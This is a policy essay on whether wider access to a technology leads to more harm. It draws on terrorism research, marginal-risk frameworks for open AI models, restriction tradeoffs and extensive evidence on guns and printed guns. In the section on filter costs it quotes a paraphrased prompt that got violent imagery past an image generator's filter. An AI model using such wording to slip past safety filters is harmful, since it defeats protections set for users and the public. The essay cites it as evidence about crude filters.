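Someone who could manage a difficult attack may still choose an easy one. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin examines these choices in *Power to the People* (2020), a history of terrorists' use of technology. Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which powerful institutions restrict a new technology, as with nuclear weapons, from open ones, in which the public can get it easily, as with dynamite. The AK-47 rifle also spread very widely. A review of the book in War on the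 Rocks attributes this to the rifle's low cost and usefulness, and to factories in several countries that supplied both legal and illegal markets.

Cronin lists ten characteristics of the technologies that violent groups find most useful. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman had proposed nine in 2007, whose initials spell MURDEROUS. Terrorism researchers have since sorted all nineteen into three groups.

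| | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the tool can do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability: how easily an attacker can exploit it | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect: what it achieves | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

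"Availability" is broader here than in the earlier definition, since it covers access, ease of use and the risk to the attacker. "Effect" includes the impression an attack makes on the public, because terrorists want to frighten people far from the attack.

Counting how many people can get a technology covers only a few of these nineteen items. A toxic chemical may be obtainable and destructive but fail badly on "uncomplicated" and "safe", while a car does well on nearly all of them. Terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles at the same time as political leaders were warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and devastating cyberattacks.

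Nobody has validated either list empirically, and some entries are debatable. To test them, researchers would have to score many technologies without knowing which ones attackers had adopted, then see whether the scores predicted what attackers chose. The political scientist Deborah Avant argues in Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-14*, that almost all of Cronin's criteria also describe technologies that are good for everyone else. Ordinary customers want cheap, simple and portable products too. The lists may therefore help explain why terrorists pass over exotic weapons, but they are much less useful for predicting which popular products terrorists will adopt.

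### If a tool removed the hard steps

If attacks have been rare because they are difficult, they may stop being rare when a new tool makes them easy. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* makes this argument about biological weapons. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, in the anthrax letters of 2001. The essay nevertheless predicts that such an attack could one day kill everyone, because the amount of knowledge, talent and resources an attacker needs keeps falling.

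Failed weapons programmes give this reply some support. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has never shown a serious ability to use them. It wanted to kill large numbers of people and had money, so technical difficulty is a better explanation than a lack of motive. A tool that removed this difficulty would be more worrying if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about how hard the work is.

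In the invented example, a tool that made four of the six steps certain to succeed would raise the weak actors' successes from 1 to 10,000, even if no more people wanted to attack. The strong actors' successes would rise only from 53 to 81.

If attacks became easier, the protection that remained would depend on why people had not attacked before. People with no wish to kill strangers still would not do so, but a terrorist who chose a knife because it was simple might well switch to something deadlier if it became just as simple. Past behaviour does not distinguish these two groups very well, because few people who want to kill will spend years on a project they expect to fail. A low number of attempts can therefore result from difficulty, even though it looks like a lack of motive.

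The new tool would also have to ease the step that stops people. If a chatbot explains everything a written source can, but the attacker still lacks the practical skill or the materials, the attack is nearly as hard as before. Montague argues that even very advanced AI would not remove the step he considers hardest, because the missing information has to come from the outside world, however much computing is available. If he is wrong about which step is hardest, or if someone else completes that step and shares the result, this protection could disappear suddenly.

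## The view that what matters is what a new tool adds, for attackers and defenders

A tool that removes the hardest step of an attack can be very dangerous even if few people have it, while a tool that only repeats what people could already do adds almost no danger. Suppose ten million people download a new program for breaking into computers, but an equally good one has been free for years, so attackers manage 1,000 break-ins this year, the same as last year. Another program goes to only a hundred people, all of whom want to shut down power stations and couldn't before. If one in ten succeeds, the second program has added ten attacks and the first has added none, although the first would look 100,000 times as worrying if we judged by how many people had access.

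People who hold this view therefore try to estimate *marginal risk*, the risk that a new tool adds beyond existing tools. In terms of the earlier identity, it is the yearly harm with the tool minus the yearly harm without it. It can be negative, because some tools help defenders more than attackers.

### Six steps and a master key

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step framework. They designed it for large general-purpose AI models that anyone can download, but it draws on methods from computer security and also fits older technologies.

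One such case is a flaw in door locks. In many offices, hotels and apartment buildings, each occupant's key opens one door and a single master key opens them all. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses the episode. The paper predates the six-step framework, but the framework fits the case well.

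1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst has to name the harm, the likely attackers and their resources. Here, a tenant or employee with one key could open every other door in the building and steal without breaking anything.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Burglars already force doors, pick locks and steal master keys, and some of them may have known Blaze's trick.
3. **List the existing defences.** Guards and cameras work against an intruder with a copied key much as they do against any other, although there is no broken door to reveal the theft.
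4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Good evidence would be a rise after 2003 in thefts without forced entry from buildings with master keys, compared with similar buildings without them. Shevlane and Dafoe report no such figures.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend themselves against the new risk.** Blaze saw "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, which owners would have to do building by building.
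6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The answer depends mainly on how many burglars already knew the trick, and on how many of the others would learn it from a research paper.

Many people must have held a key to such a building in 2003. Blaze's paper changed what they could do with the key, but not how many people had one. The framework highlights that change, but nobody can say how much harm it caused without the evidence in step 4.

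Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in two AI examples. They found it considerable for models that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but users could tune an open model to a specific person, after which others needed little skill to use it, and many of these models could run on a phone or laptop. They rated the marginal risk as low for programs that search software for flaws, because attackers and defenders already had automated tools. That rating is now out of date. AI models have become much better at finding flaws since early 2024, and they had assumed that such progress would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

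### When publication helps the defenders

What a new tool or discovery adds for attackers depends on whether they would have got it anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that published research most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. A paper with a million readers may therefore help only a few hundred attackers. If the paper comes with a ready-made program, many less skilled people can use the discovery too.

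Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the problem, a solution exists, and they can distribute it easily. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to computers worldwide, though some owners install it late or never.

Human bodies cannot be updated automatically, as software can. Scientists may need years to develop a vaccine, and decades of work had produced none against HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Health workers then have to vaccinate people one at a time. Cities and large industrial sites are also hard to protect, because they offer so many targets. A drone can approach an oil facility from any direction and hit any of many points, so the owner cannot simply block its path.

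Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of a technology that helps attackers more than defenders. If scientists had published the details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own.

Whether publishing a software flaw does good or harm can depend on how long the fix takes. Suppose attackers quietly use a flaw five times a week, and the software's maker would take a year to find it on its own. If the flaw is published, the maker learns of it at once, but attacks rise to 50 a week until the fix is in place.

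| | Attacks if nobody publishes | Attacks if somebody publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The fix takes 4 weeks | 280 | 200 |
| The fix takes 52 weeks | 520 | 2,600 |

With these invented numbers, publication prevents 80 attacks when the fix is quick and causes 2,080 when it is slow.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that programmers can't patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases. Their conclusion covers only the effects on security, and the general benefits of open science could still outweigh them.

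### What a restriction costs

Even when a tool adds risk, restricting it can do more harm than good, because almost any measure against misuse also gets in the way of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they assess it by multiplying two ratios:

> Value Ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) / (number of uses × average benefit)
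>
> Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught × effect on each) / (share of legitimate uses caught × effect on each)

If the product of the two ratios is above one, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. Suppose people use a tool legitimately a million times a year and misuse it 100 times, and each legitimate use produces one unit of benefit while each misuse does 1,000 units of harm. The Value Ratio is 0.1, so the tool does ten times as much good as harm. A filter that stops 60% of the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 30, and the product is 3. It prevents 60,000 units of harm and destroys 20,000 units of benefit. A cruder filter that stops 60% of the misuses but 20% of the legitimate uses has a product of only 0.3, and people would be better off without that filter.

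Real filters have been crude. When Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked requests for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. But they warned that a user could still get violent images by asking for something like a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

Access to other tools affects both sides of this calculation. If nine in ten of the blocked attackers switch to an equivalent tool, the better filter prevents only 6,000 units of harm, which is less than legitimate users lose. But if legitimate users switch as readily, their loss falls to 2,000 units and the product is still 3. An equivalent tool therefore makes a restriction less important, but the restriction does more harm than good only if attackers switch much more readily than legitimate users.

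Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, by limiting the damage or punishing the offender, because it is then easier to tell who is doing harm. They see a stronger case for restricting a capability when later measures are too weak or the possible harm is very large. Governments restrict access to nuclear weapons partly because nobody has a good defence against them.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

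Restrictions also become harder to maintain as a technology gets cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that society should also reduce the harm a capability does once people have it. The paper calls this adaptation and divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy.

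The main example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away sensitive information. The company can make it harder to find staff names and addresses, so that the criminal sends fewer emails (avoidance). It can train staff and limit who may open important files, so that fewer emails succeed (defence). It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that the criminal gains less from a success (remedy). In the identity, the number of people with access stays the same, while avoidance lowers the share of them who are able to attack or who try, defence lowers the success rate, and remedy lowers the damage.

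Defenders benefit most from a new tool if they can use it before attackers do. Developers and selected partners often have the most capable AI systems some time before anything similar becomes widely available. If defenders use those systems to find and fix software flaws in the meantime, attackers will find fewer flaws when they get similar tools. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing systems in stages to give defenders that time.

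Defenders may not get much time to adapt. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimated that downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Software engineers can do a lot in a year, but adaptation elsewhere has often been much slower. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to introduce measures against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

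### A baseline that keeps moving

Marginal risk depends on what an analyst compares the new tool with. If analysts compare it with the latest tools already available, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model raises the yearly risk of some catastrophe by 10% over the model before it. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the risk is 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty.

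*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome, and its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. The essay *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total still rises by about 10%.

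Marginal comparisons can also miss a large harm even when each one is correct. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can point out that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero even though the worker has cancer. Courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

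Williams and colleagues also think a second dangerous AI model may add risk even when one already exists. Attackers may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may do more damage by using both. This matters because several developers' policies let them take rivals' models into account.

Supporters of the marginal-risk framework can answer much of this by choosing a better baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could compare every model with the technology of 2023. The twentieth release in the example would then count as part of a 6.7-fold increase. A baseline can also become stricter over time. A principle common in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system.

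Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that small increases can compound. They want developers to retest a model after every material change and to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. Shevlane and Dafoe had proposed a simpler check for researchers who excuse a risky publication by saying somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Such researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make.

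A developer still cannot use a fixed baseline to work out what holding back one model would achieve. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba matched the capability of one open-weight release within weeks, without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Holding back that release might have gained defenders only those weeks. Comparing a model with the latest tools is the right way to estimate that gain, but only a comparison with the tools available at a fixed date shows how dangerous the whole series of models has become.

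### Slow defenders and missing evidence

New tools can help defenders only if defenders use them. A large technology company can try a new security tool on the day it appears, while a small hospital may depend on old machines that nobody there knows how to update. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

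Attackers can also adapt. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles. When its makers filtered out the articles that a detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* replies that safeguards inside a model are only one line of defence. Social media platforms can remove harmful content, security firms can fix flaws, and suppliers can control dangerous materials, so a small organisation does not have to do everything itself. This reply is good where a few capable companies stand between the attacker and the victim, as with most email, but weaker where each victim has to replace a lock or a machine. Tse and colleagues argue that downloadable models help defenders by letting them work on their own computers. They accept, however,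 that the overall risk will fall only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers' capabilities.

The evidence needed to judge this is often missing when a developer has to decide whether to release a tool. Nobody has yet used the tool outside a test, and the developer of a downloadable model cannot take it back after release. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps of their framework. They concluded that the studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. The gaps do not show that the increase was zero, either. The framework also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and it gives no way to weigh risks against benefits.

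Total risk is even harder to estimate than the risk a new tool adds. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence about their absolute probability. But researchers can compare how well people do a task with and without a tool, without knowing how many people will attempt an attack. A limited release to vetted users can provide more evidence while the developer can still stop the release.

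How long a developer should wait for such evidence depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether it can be undone. A company can reasonably release a product and watch what happens if it can withdraw the product and the likely harm is modest. But when anyone can keep a copy forever and the worst outcome is a catastrophe, finding out more is usually worth losing a few months of benefit.

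## Guns: does wider availability lead to more harm?

If wider access to any technology leads to more harm, it should do so with guns, because a buyer gets a finished weapon and has few steps left before using it. Governments have also counted gun deaths for decades, so researchers can test whether wider access increases them. It clearly leads to more suicides and probably to more homicides, though for homicide the number of guns matters less than who can reach one during a quarrel.

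### Guns, owners and deaths

Civilians held about 857 million guns at the end of 2017, up from 650 million in 2006, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings*. The Survey, a research centre in Geneva, still gives that estimate, but the real number is almost certainly higher by now. Its head of data said the world's stock grows every year and that manufacturers make about 13 million new guns a year for the American market alone, according to Swissinfo. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023) gives estimates of the American stock ranging from 265 million to 393 million guns. The higher figure comes from the Small Arms Survey and would give Americans 46% of the world's civilian guns.

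Estimates of how many US adults own a gun vary. Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, used a December 2024 survey in which 28.6% of adults said they owned a working gun, equivalent to about 76 million people. YouGov's *Guns* (2026) found 20% in April 2026. Many other people have access to a gun owned by someone they live with. *Factors Associated With Prioritizing Quick Firearm Access Over Suicide Prevention* found that 39.4% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey had access to a gun at home.

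Guns killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024, including 27,593 by suicide and 15,364 by homicide (Gramlich, 2026, *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*). The total for 2025 was lower, at nearly 39,000, according to Strain's *Understanding Life in the Gunocracy*.

Mass shootings account for few of these deaths under any definition. The FBI counted 23 people killed by "active shooters" in 2024, while the Gun Violence Archive, which includes any incident in which at least four people are shot, counted 510. The Rockefeller Institute's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) uses a narrow definition and lists 20 attacks in 2025, which killed 36 people and injured 97. Each was carried out by a man acting alone.

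Dividing these numbers by 393 million guns and 76.2 million owners gives rough yearly misuse rates:

| | Number | Per gun | Per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides, 2024 | 15,364 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Gun suicides, 2024 | 27,593 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Mass public shooters, 2025 | 20 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 3.8 million |

About one American gun owner in four million carries out a mass public shooting each year (last row), compared with the "one in a million" that Bostrom and Sotos used for people who would commit an atrocity. There are so many owners that even this extremely low rate means an attack every two or three weeks.

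These rates are crude because they count every death as one act by one owner, though some killers shoot several people and many use a stolen or borrowed gun. They also leave out robberies, threats and the 50,000 to 150,000 people a year whom hospitals treat for nonfatal gunshot wounds. With YouGov's figure for gun ownership, the homicide rate would be about one in 3,500.

An average over all guns also hides large differences between types of gun. In the FBI's 2024 data, rifles accounted for 3% of gun murders and handguns for 53%, although police had not recorded the type in most of the remaining cases. In the mass public shootings of 2025, rifles made up 37% of the guns. Rifles therefore matter much more for preventing mass shootings than for reducing murders overall.

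A misuse rate also cannot tell anyone how many of the victims would have lived if the attacker had had no gun.

### The same attack with a different weapon

In the 1950s the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang studied killings in Philadelphia and suggested that few would have been avoided if no gun had been present, because someone who meant to kill would have used another weapon. If that is right, access to guns affects which weapon killers use but has little effect on how many people they kill.

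In *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968), Franklin Zimring used Chicago police records covering about three years to compare how often victims of gun and knife attacks died. About 12% of people attacked with guns died, compared with 2.4% of those attacked with knives, so gun attacks were about five times as deadly.

That could mean that people who intend to kill choose guns, so Zimring looked for signs of intent. Most gun and knife killings grew out of quarrels, often between people who knew each other. Most people who killed with a gun had wounded the victim only once, although a determined killer could have fired again, and many knife attackers had stabbed their victims repeatedly or in vital areas. He concluded that many attackers had no settled intention either to kill or to spare the victim, and that whether the victim died often depended on the weapon. Criminologists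 call this the *instrumentality effect*. In the earlier identity, a gun raises the success rate of an attack even if it has no effect on how many people attack.

Zimring could not rule out differences in intent that police files don't record. Anthony Braga and Philip Cook came closer to doing so in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury in Criminal Assaults* (2018) by comparing shootings with other shootings. They used Boston police files from 2010 to 2014 and could establish the calibre, roughly the width of the bullet, for 183 people who died and 184 who survived. The odds of death were about 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one, and about 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre one.

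Calibre had no clear relation to the number of wounds, their location or the circumstances of the shooting. A relation would be expected if more determined or more skilful attackers had used larger-calibre guns. Braga and Cook estimated that if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun, the city would have had about 40% fewer gun homicides, with the same number of armed people and shootings.

These results counter much of the substitution argument. If everyone who committed a gun homicide in the United States in 2024 had made the same attack with a knife, and Zimring's ratio still held, about 3,000 people would have died instead of 15,364. The actual reduction would be smaller, since some killers plan carefully and would try harder with a knife. But attackers would have to try much harder for as many people to die.

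### Suicide

The relation between guns and suicide is stronger. After a ten-year programme on gun policy, RAND (2026) reports that differences in household gun ownership are associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates among American states. No other factor it examined predicted suicide rates as well. Some states don't fit the pattern, such as Alaska and Colorado, which have considerably higher suicide rates than states with similar gun ownership.

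A correlation between gun ownership and suicide across states could have other explanations. People in states with more guns may be lonelier or have worse medical care, and people who already intend to kill themselves may buy a gun to do it.

*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (David Studdert and colleagues, 2020) linked the state's records of handgun sales to deaths among 26 million adults over 12 years. About 676,000 of these adults acquired a handgun during the study. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at more than three times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned them at about seven times the rate of other women.

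The risk of suicide was highest just after the first purchase, so some people clearly bought a gun to kill themselves. But 52% of the owners' gun suicides happened more than a year after the purchase. The owners also did not have higher rates of suicide by other methods, although we would expect higher rates if they had simply been more suicidal than their neighbours. The study can't rule out every hidden difference between people who buy handguns and people who don't, but to explain the results, such a difference would have to be very large and affect almost nothing except gun suicide.

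Soldiers offer a better test because they do not choose whether to have a gun. Israeli conscripts used to take their rifles home at weekends, but in 2006 the army began requiring many of them to leave the rifles on base. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents*, found that the suicide rate then fell by 40%. Nearly all of the fall was in weekend gun suicides, and the weekday rate hardly changed. The army was improving its suicide prevention in other ways at about the same time, but better counselling would have reduced weekday suicides too.

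Switzerland made a similar change unintentionally when it halved the size of its army in 2003, because its soldiers keep their weapons at home. Thomas Reisch and colleagues (2013) found that suicides then fell among men of military age but not among women or older men. They estimated that suicides by other methods replaced about a fifth of the prevented gun suicides.

Many suicidal crises are short, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Locking a gun away, or having soldiers leave their rifles on base for the weekend, can therefore prevent a suicide rather than just delay it, even though the person will soon have access to a gun again.

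### What gun laws change

Most evidence on homicide comes from changes in the law. Several American states require a *permit to purchase*, which usually means a buyer must apply to the police and pass a background check before getting a handgun. Connecticut introduced such a law in 1995 and Missouri repealed one in 2007.

Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) studied both changes in *Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide in 4 US States*. They compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier death rates had followed a similar path. Connecticut had about 28% fewer gun homicides than its comparison, and Missouri had about 47% more after the repeal. The opposite effects are reassuring, because they are what we would expect if licensing reduces gun homicides. But these are only two states, and other events may have contributed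 to Missouri's increase, including the unrest that followed a police shooting in Ferguson in 2014.

RAND's latest review, which covers 207 studies, is more cautious. RAND has become more confident that permit laws reduce homicide, but it still rates the evidence as only "limited", the lowest of its three positive grades, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). The grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

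| Law | Apparent effect | RAND's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage where children live | Fewer gun suicides, accidents and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age to buy | Fewer gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| "Stand your ground" (wider right to kill in self-defence in public) | More homicides | Supportive |
| "Shall issue" (officials must grant a carry permit to anyone who qualifies) | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
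| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| No guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders | Fewer killings of partners | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer homicides | Limited |
| "Red flag" orders (courts remove guns from people in crisis) | Fewer suicides | Limited |

The four laws with the best evidence have little effect on the total number of guns. A family that buys a safe owns as many guns as before, but its teenager can no longer reach them. The carry laws instead make guns easier to reach. Since 2013, 29 states have gone further and dropped the need for a permit to carry a concealed handgun, according to Parker in *Guns in Public*. Most of the people affected could already keep a handgun at home, and the change made it easier for them to have it with them in a bar or a car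 park.

Estimates of any single law's effect deserve some suspicion because states often pass several gun laws together and there are only 50 states to compare. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, add that researchers who combine the laws into a single score have to assume that one law can substitute for another. Nobody knows the effects of the laws that RAND could not grade.

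### Australia's buyback

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in 1996, Australia banned several types of gun, bought hundreds of thousands of them back from their owners and tightened licensing. The national stock of guns fell by a third, according to *The Port Arthur massacre and the National Firearms Agreement*.

Researchers still disagree about the effects of Australia's 1996 gun reforms, although they largely use the same death statistics. Simon Chapman and colleagues found in *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (2006) that gun deaths, gun homicides and gun suicides all fell at least twice as fast after the reforms as before. Australia had 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the ten and a half years after. Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007), found a significant effect only on gun suicide. *The Australian firearms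 buyback and its effect on gun deaths* estimated from the data when the trend changed, instead of assuming that it changed in 1996, and found no large effect on gun homicide or gun suicide.

Studies of Australia's gun laws can disagree so much because gun deaths were already falling. If a rate is already halving every decade, the estimated effect of the law depends on how the researcher projects the earlier trend. Australia also has few homicides, so a real improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) reports that suicides by other methods fell by 4.4% a year. This is evidence against large-scale switching from guns to other methods, but it also suggests that something besides the gun laws was saving lives.

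The absence of mass shootings is harder to explain away. At the old rate, Australia would have had between seven and eight in those ten and a half years, but it had none. If mass shootings occurred independently, the chance of that would have been about one in 2,000. They may not be independent, since one massacre can inspire another. The long lull also ended eventually. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney.

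In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders consider the evidence of an effect strongest for gun suicides, mass shootings and homicides of women. That seems about right. The buyback probably saved lives, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

### Places with many guns and few murders

Switzerland has more than one civilian gun for every four residents and a homicide rate well below one per 100,000. Sceptics are right that the number of guns alone can't explain this. It also can't explain the differences within the United States. Idaho, where guns are very common, had 1.3 gun homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, while Washington, D.C., had 18.0.

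The same two places swap positions for suicide, with 13.7 gun suicides per 100,000 people in Idaho and 1.5 in Washington. People in despair live everywhere, so gun suicide depends heavily on whether they can get a gun. Deadly quarrels are much more concentrated in particular neighbourhoods and among fairly small groups of young men, so a few hundred extra handguns in one of those neighbourhoods might affect the murder rate, while a hundred thousand extra rifles in rural Idaho will hardly affect it.

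Motive also differs between countries. Americans committed about 4,800 homicides *without* guns in 2024, or 1.4 per 100,000 people. That is higher than Switzerland's rate for all homicides, so the United States would have a murder problem even without guns. Venezuela and El Salvador have more than three times the American rate of gun deaths, with far fewer guns per person. The number of guns alone doesn't explain differences in mass public shootings either. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) puts the American share at 16% to 26% of the world's total, which is several times the country's share of people but at most about half its share of guns.

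Counts over time are no better a guide. Nearly 30 million American adults acquired guns between 2021 and 2024, more than 11 million of them for the first time, according to Medical Xpress' *Nearly 30 million Americans bought guns after the pandemic* (2026). Gun homicides fell by 27% over the same years. Fear of crime probably led some of the new owners to buy, which is the reverse causation that sceptics describe, and most new owners were never likely to shoot anybody.

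This evidence shows that access to guns multiplies existing violence, not that guns are harmless where murder is rare. At Zimring's five-to-one ratio, guns add hundreds of deaths in a city with thousands of serious assaults, but almost none in a village that has one such assault every few years.

### Defensive use

Owners also use guns to protect themselves, and a count of deaths leaves out the crimes this prevents. The economist William English estimates from a survey of more than 51,000 adults that owners use guns defensively about 2.2 million times a year. Nobody fired in 76.3% of the incidents. English presented these results to the US Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports people challenging bans on certain rifles.

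Other estimates are much lower. *Defensive Gun Use Statistics* (2026) cites a figure of about 65,000 defensive uses a year, based on the federal survey of crime victims. English found that 37.6% of gun owners had at some time used a gun defensively, whereas *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (Anestis, Burke and colleagues, 2025) found that 91.7% of 3,000 adults with access to a gun never had. Differences in wording could explain part of that gap, but surely not all. In *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use*, Azrael and colleagues (2025) argued that English's earlier 2021 survey could not support a reliable estimate. English replies that the new survey fixes the problems they raised.

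Rare events are very hard to measure by asking people. *You Got Me* (Cook and Ludwig, 1996) analysed a 1994 survey whose answers implied that at least 1.5 million adults, less than 1% of American adults, had used a gun in self-defence that year. If nobody had done so, but one person in a hundred had misremembered the date, exaggerated or ticked the wrong box, the estimate would have been even higher. Errors in the other direction matter much less, because so few people have a real use that they could forget to mention.

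Even a perfect count of defensive gun uses would not settle the matter, because both men in a bar fight may sincerely believe they drew in self-defence. Studies of carry laws avoid this difficulty by looking at crime as a whole. RAND's review finds that violent crime rises when states make it easier to carry a gun, whereas it should fall if armed citizens prevented far more violence than they caused.

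### Printed guns

3D printers gave people a new way to get a gun, and the number of times gun designs were downloaded became a new concern. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the files for a plastic pistol, the Liberator. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department told the group to take them down. By then, anyone could still get copies from other websites.

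Very few of those downloads became weapons in a crime. Everytown, an American organisation that campaigns for gun control, asked about 20 city police departments how many printed guns they had recovered. The number rose from just over 30 in 2020 to about 325 in 2024. Many people presumably downloaded the files out of curiosity or as a protest. The rest needed a printer, patience and some skill. An American who wants a gun for a robbery can usually get an ordinary one more easily, so a printed gun adds little to what he could already do.

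Printed guns may nevertheless be fairly common by now. Fletcher and colleagues estimate that Americans own 10.1 million privately made guns, most of them assembled from kits or unfinished parts, and that 1.6 million of these were printed. But the estimate for printed guns is based on only 60 guns in the survey, and only about 1% of respondents reported any privately made gun. Such a small fraction also makes surveys of defensive gun use unreliable, so the true number of printed guns could be much lower.

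Police recovered 1,629 privately made guns of all kinds in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Officers learning to recognise and report these guns may explain some of that sixteenfold increase, but probably not all of it. Kits, which need less skill than printing, seem to have spread among criminals before printed guns did.

Printed guns make the most difference where ordinary guns are hard to get. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made weapons, some with printed parts. The weapons jammed repeatedly and he failed to get through the door, but he killed two people nearby. Designs have improved since then. Prosecutors say that the pistol used to kill the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 was partly printed. In 2014, the number of downloads would have been a poor guide to the danger because it greatly overstated it, and the crimes committed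 by then gave no indication of the rise that began several years later.

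## Chemical weapons: why have so few people used them?

Access does not seem to be the main limit on the harm terrorists do with chemical weapons. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and industry now makes and ships some of the same substances in enormous quantities, but terrorists have hardly ever used them. When they have, they have usually killed fewer people than a bomb would have.

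### Chemicals among other weapons

The main record is the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from public reports. It leaves out ordinary crimes, such as poisoning a relative, and attacks by governments. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) used the database to compare weapons from 1970 to 2019. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) picked out attacks from the same years in which a chemical was the main weapon.

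| | Attacks | Share of attacks | Deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives or guns | about 127,000 | 75.6% | about 228,000 | 67.1% |
| Chemicals | 292 | 0.17% | 284 | 0.08% |
| All weapons | 168,003 | 100% | 339,435 | 100% |

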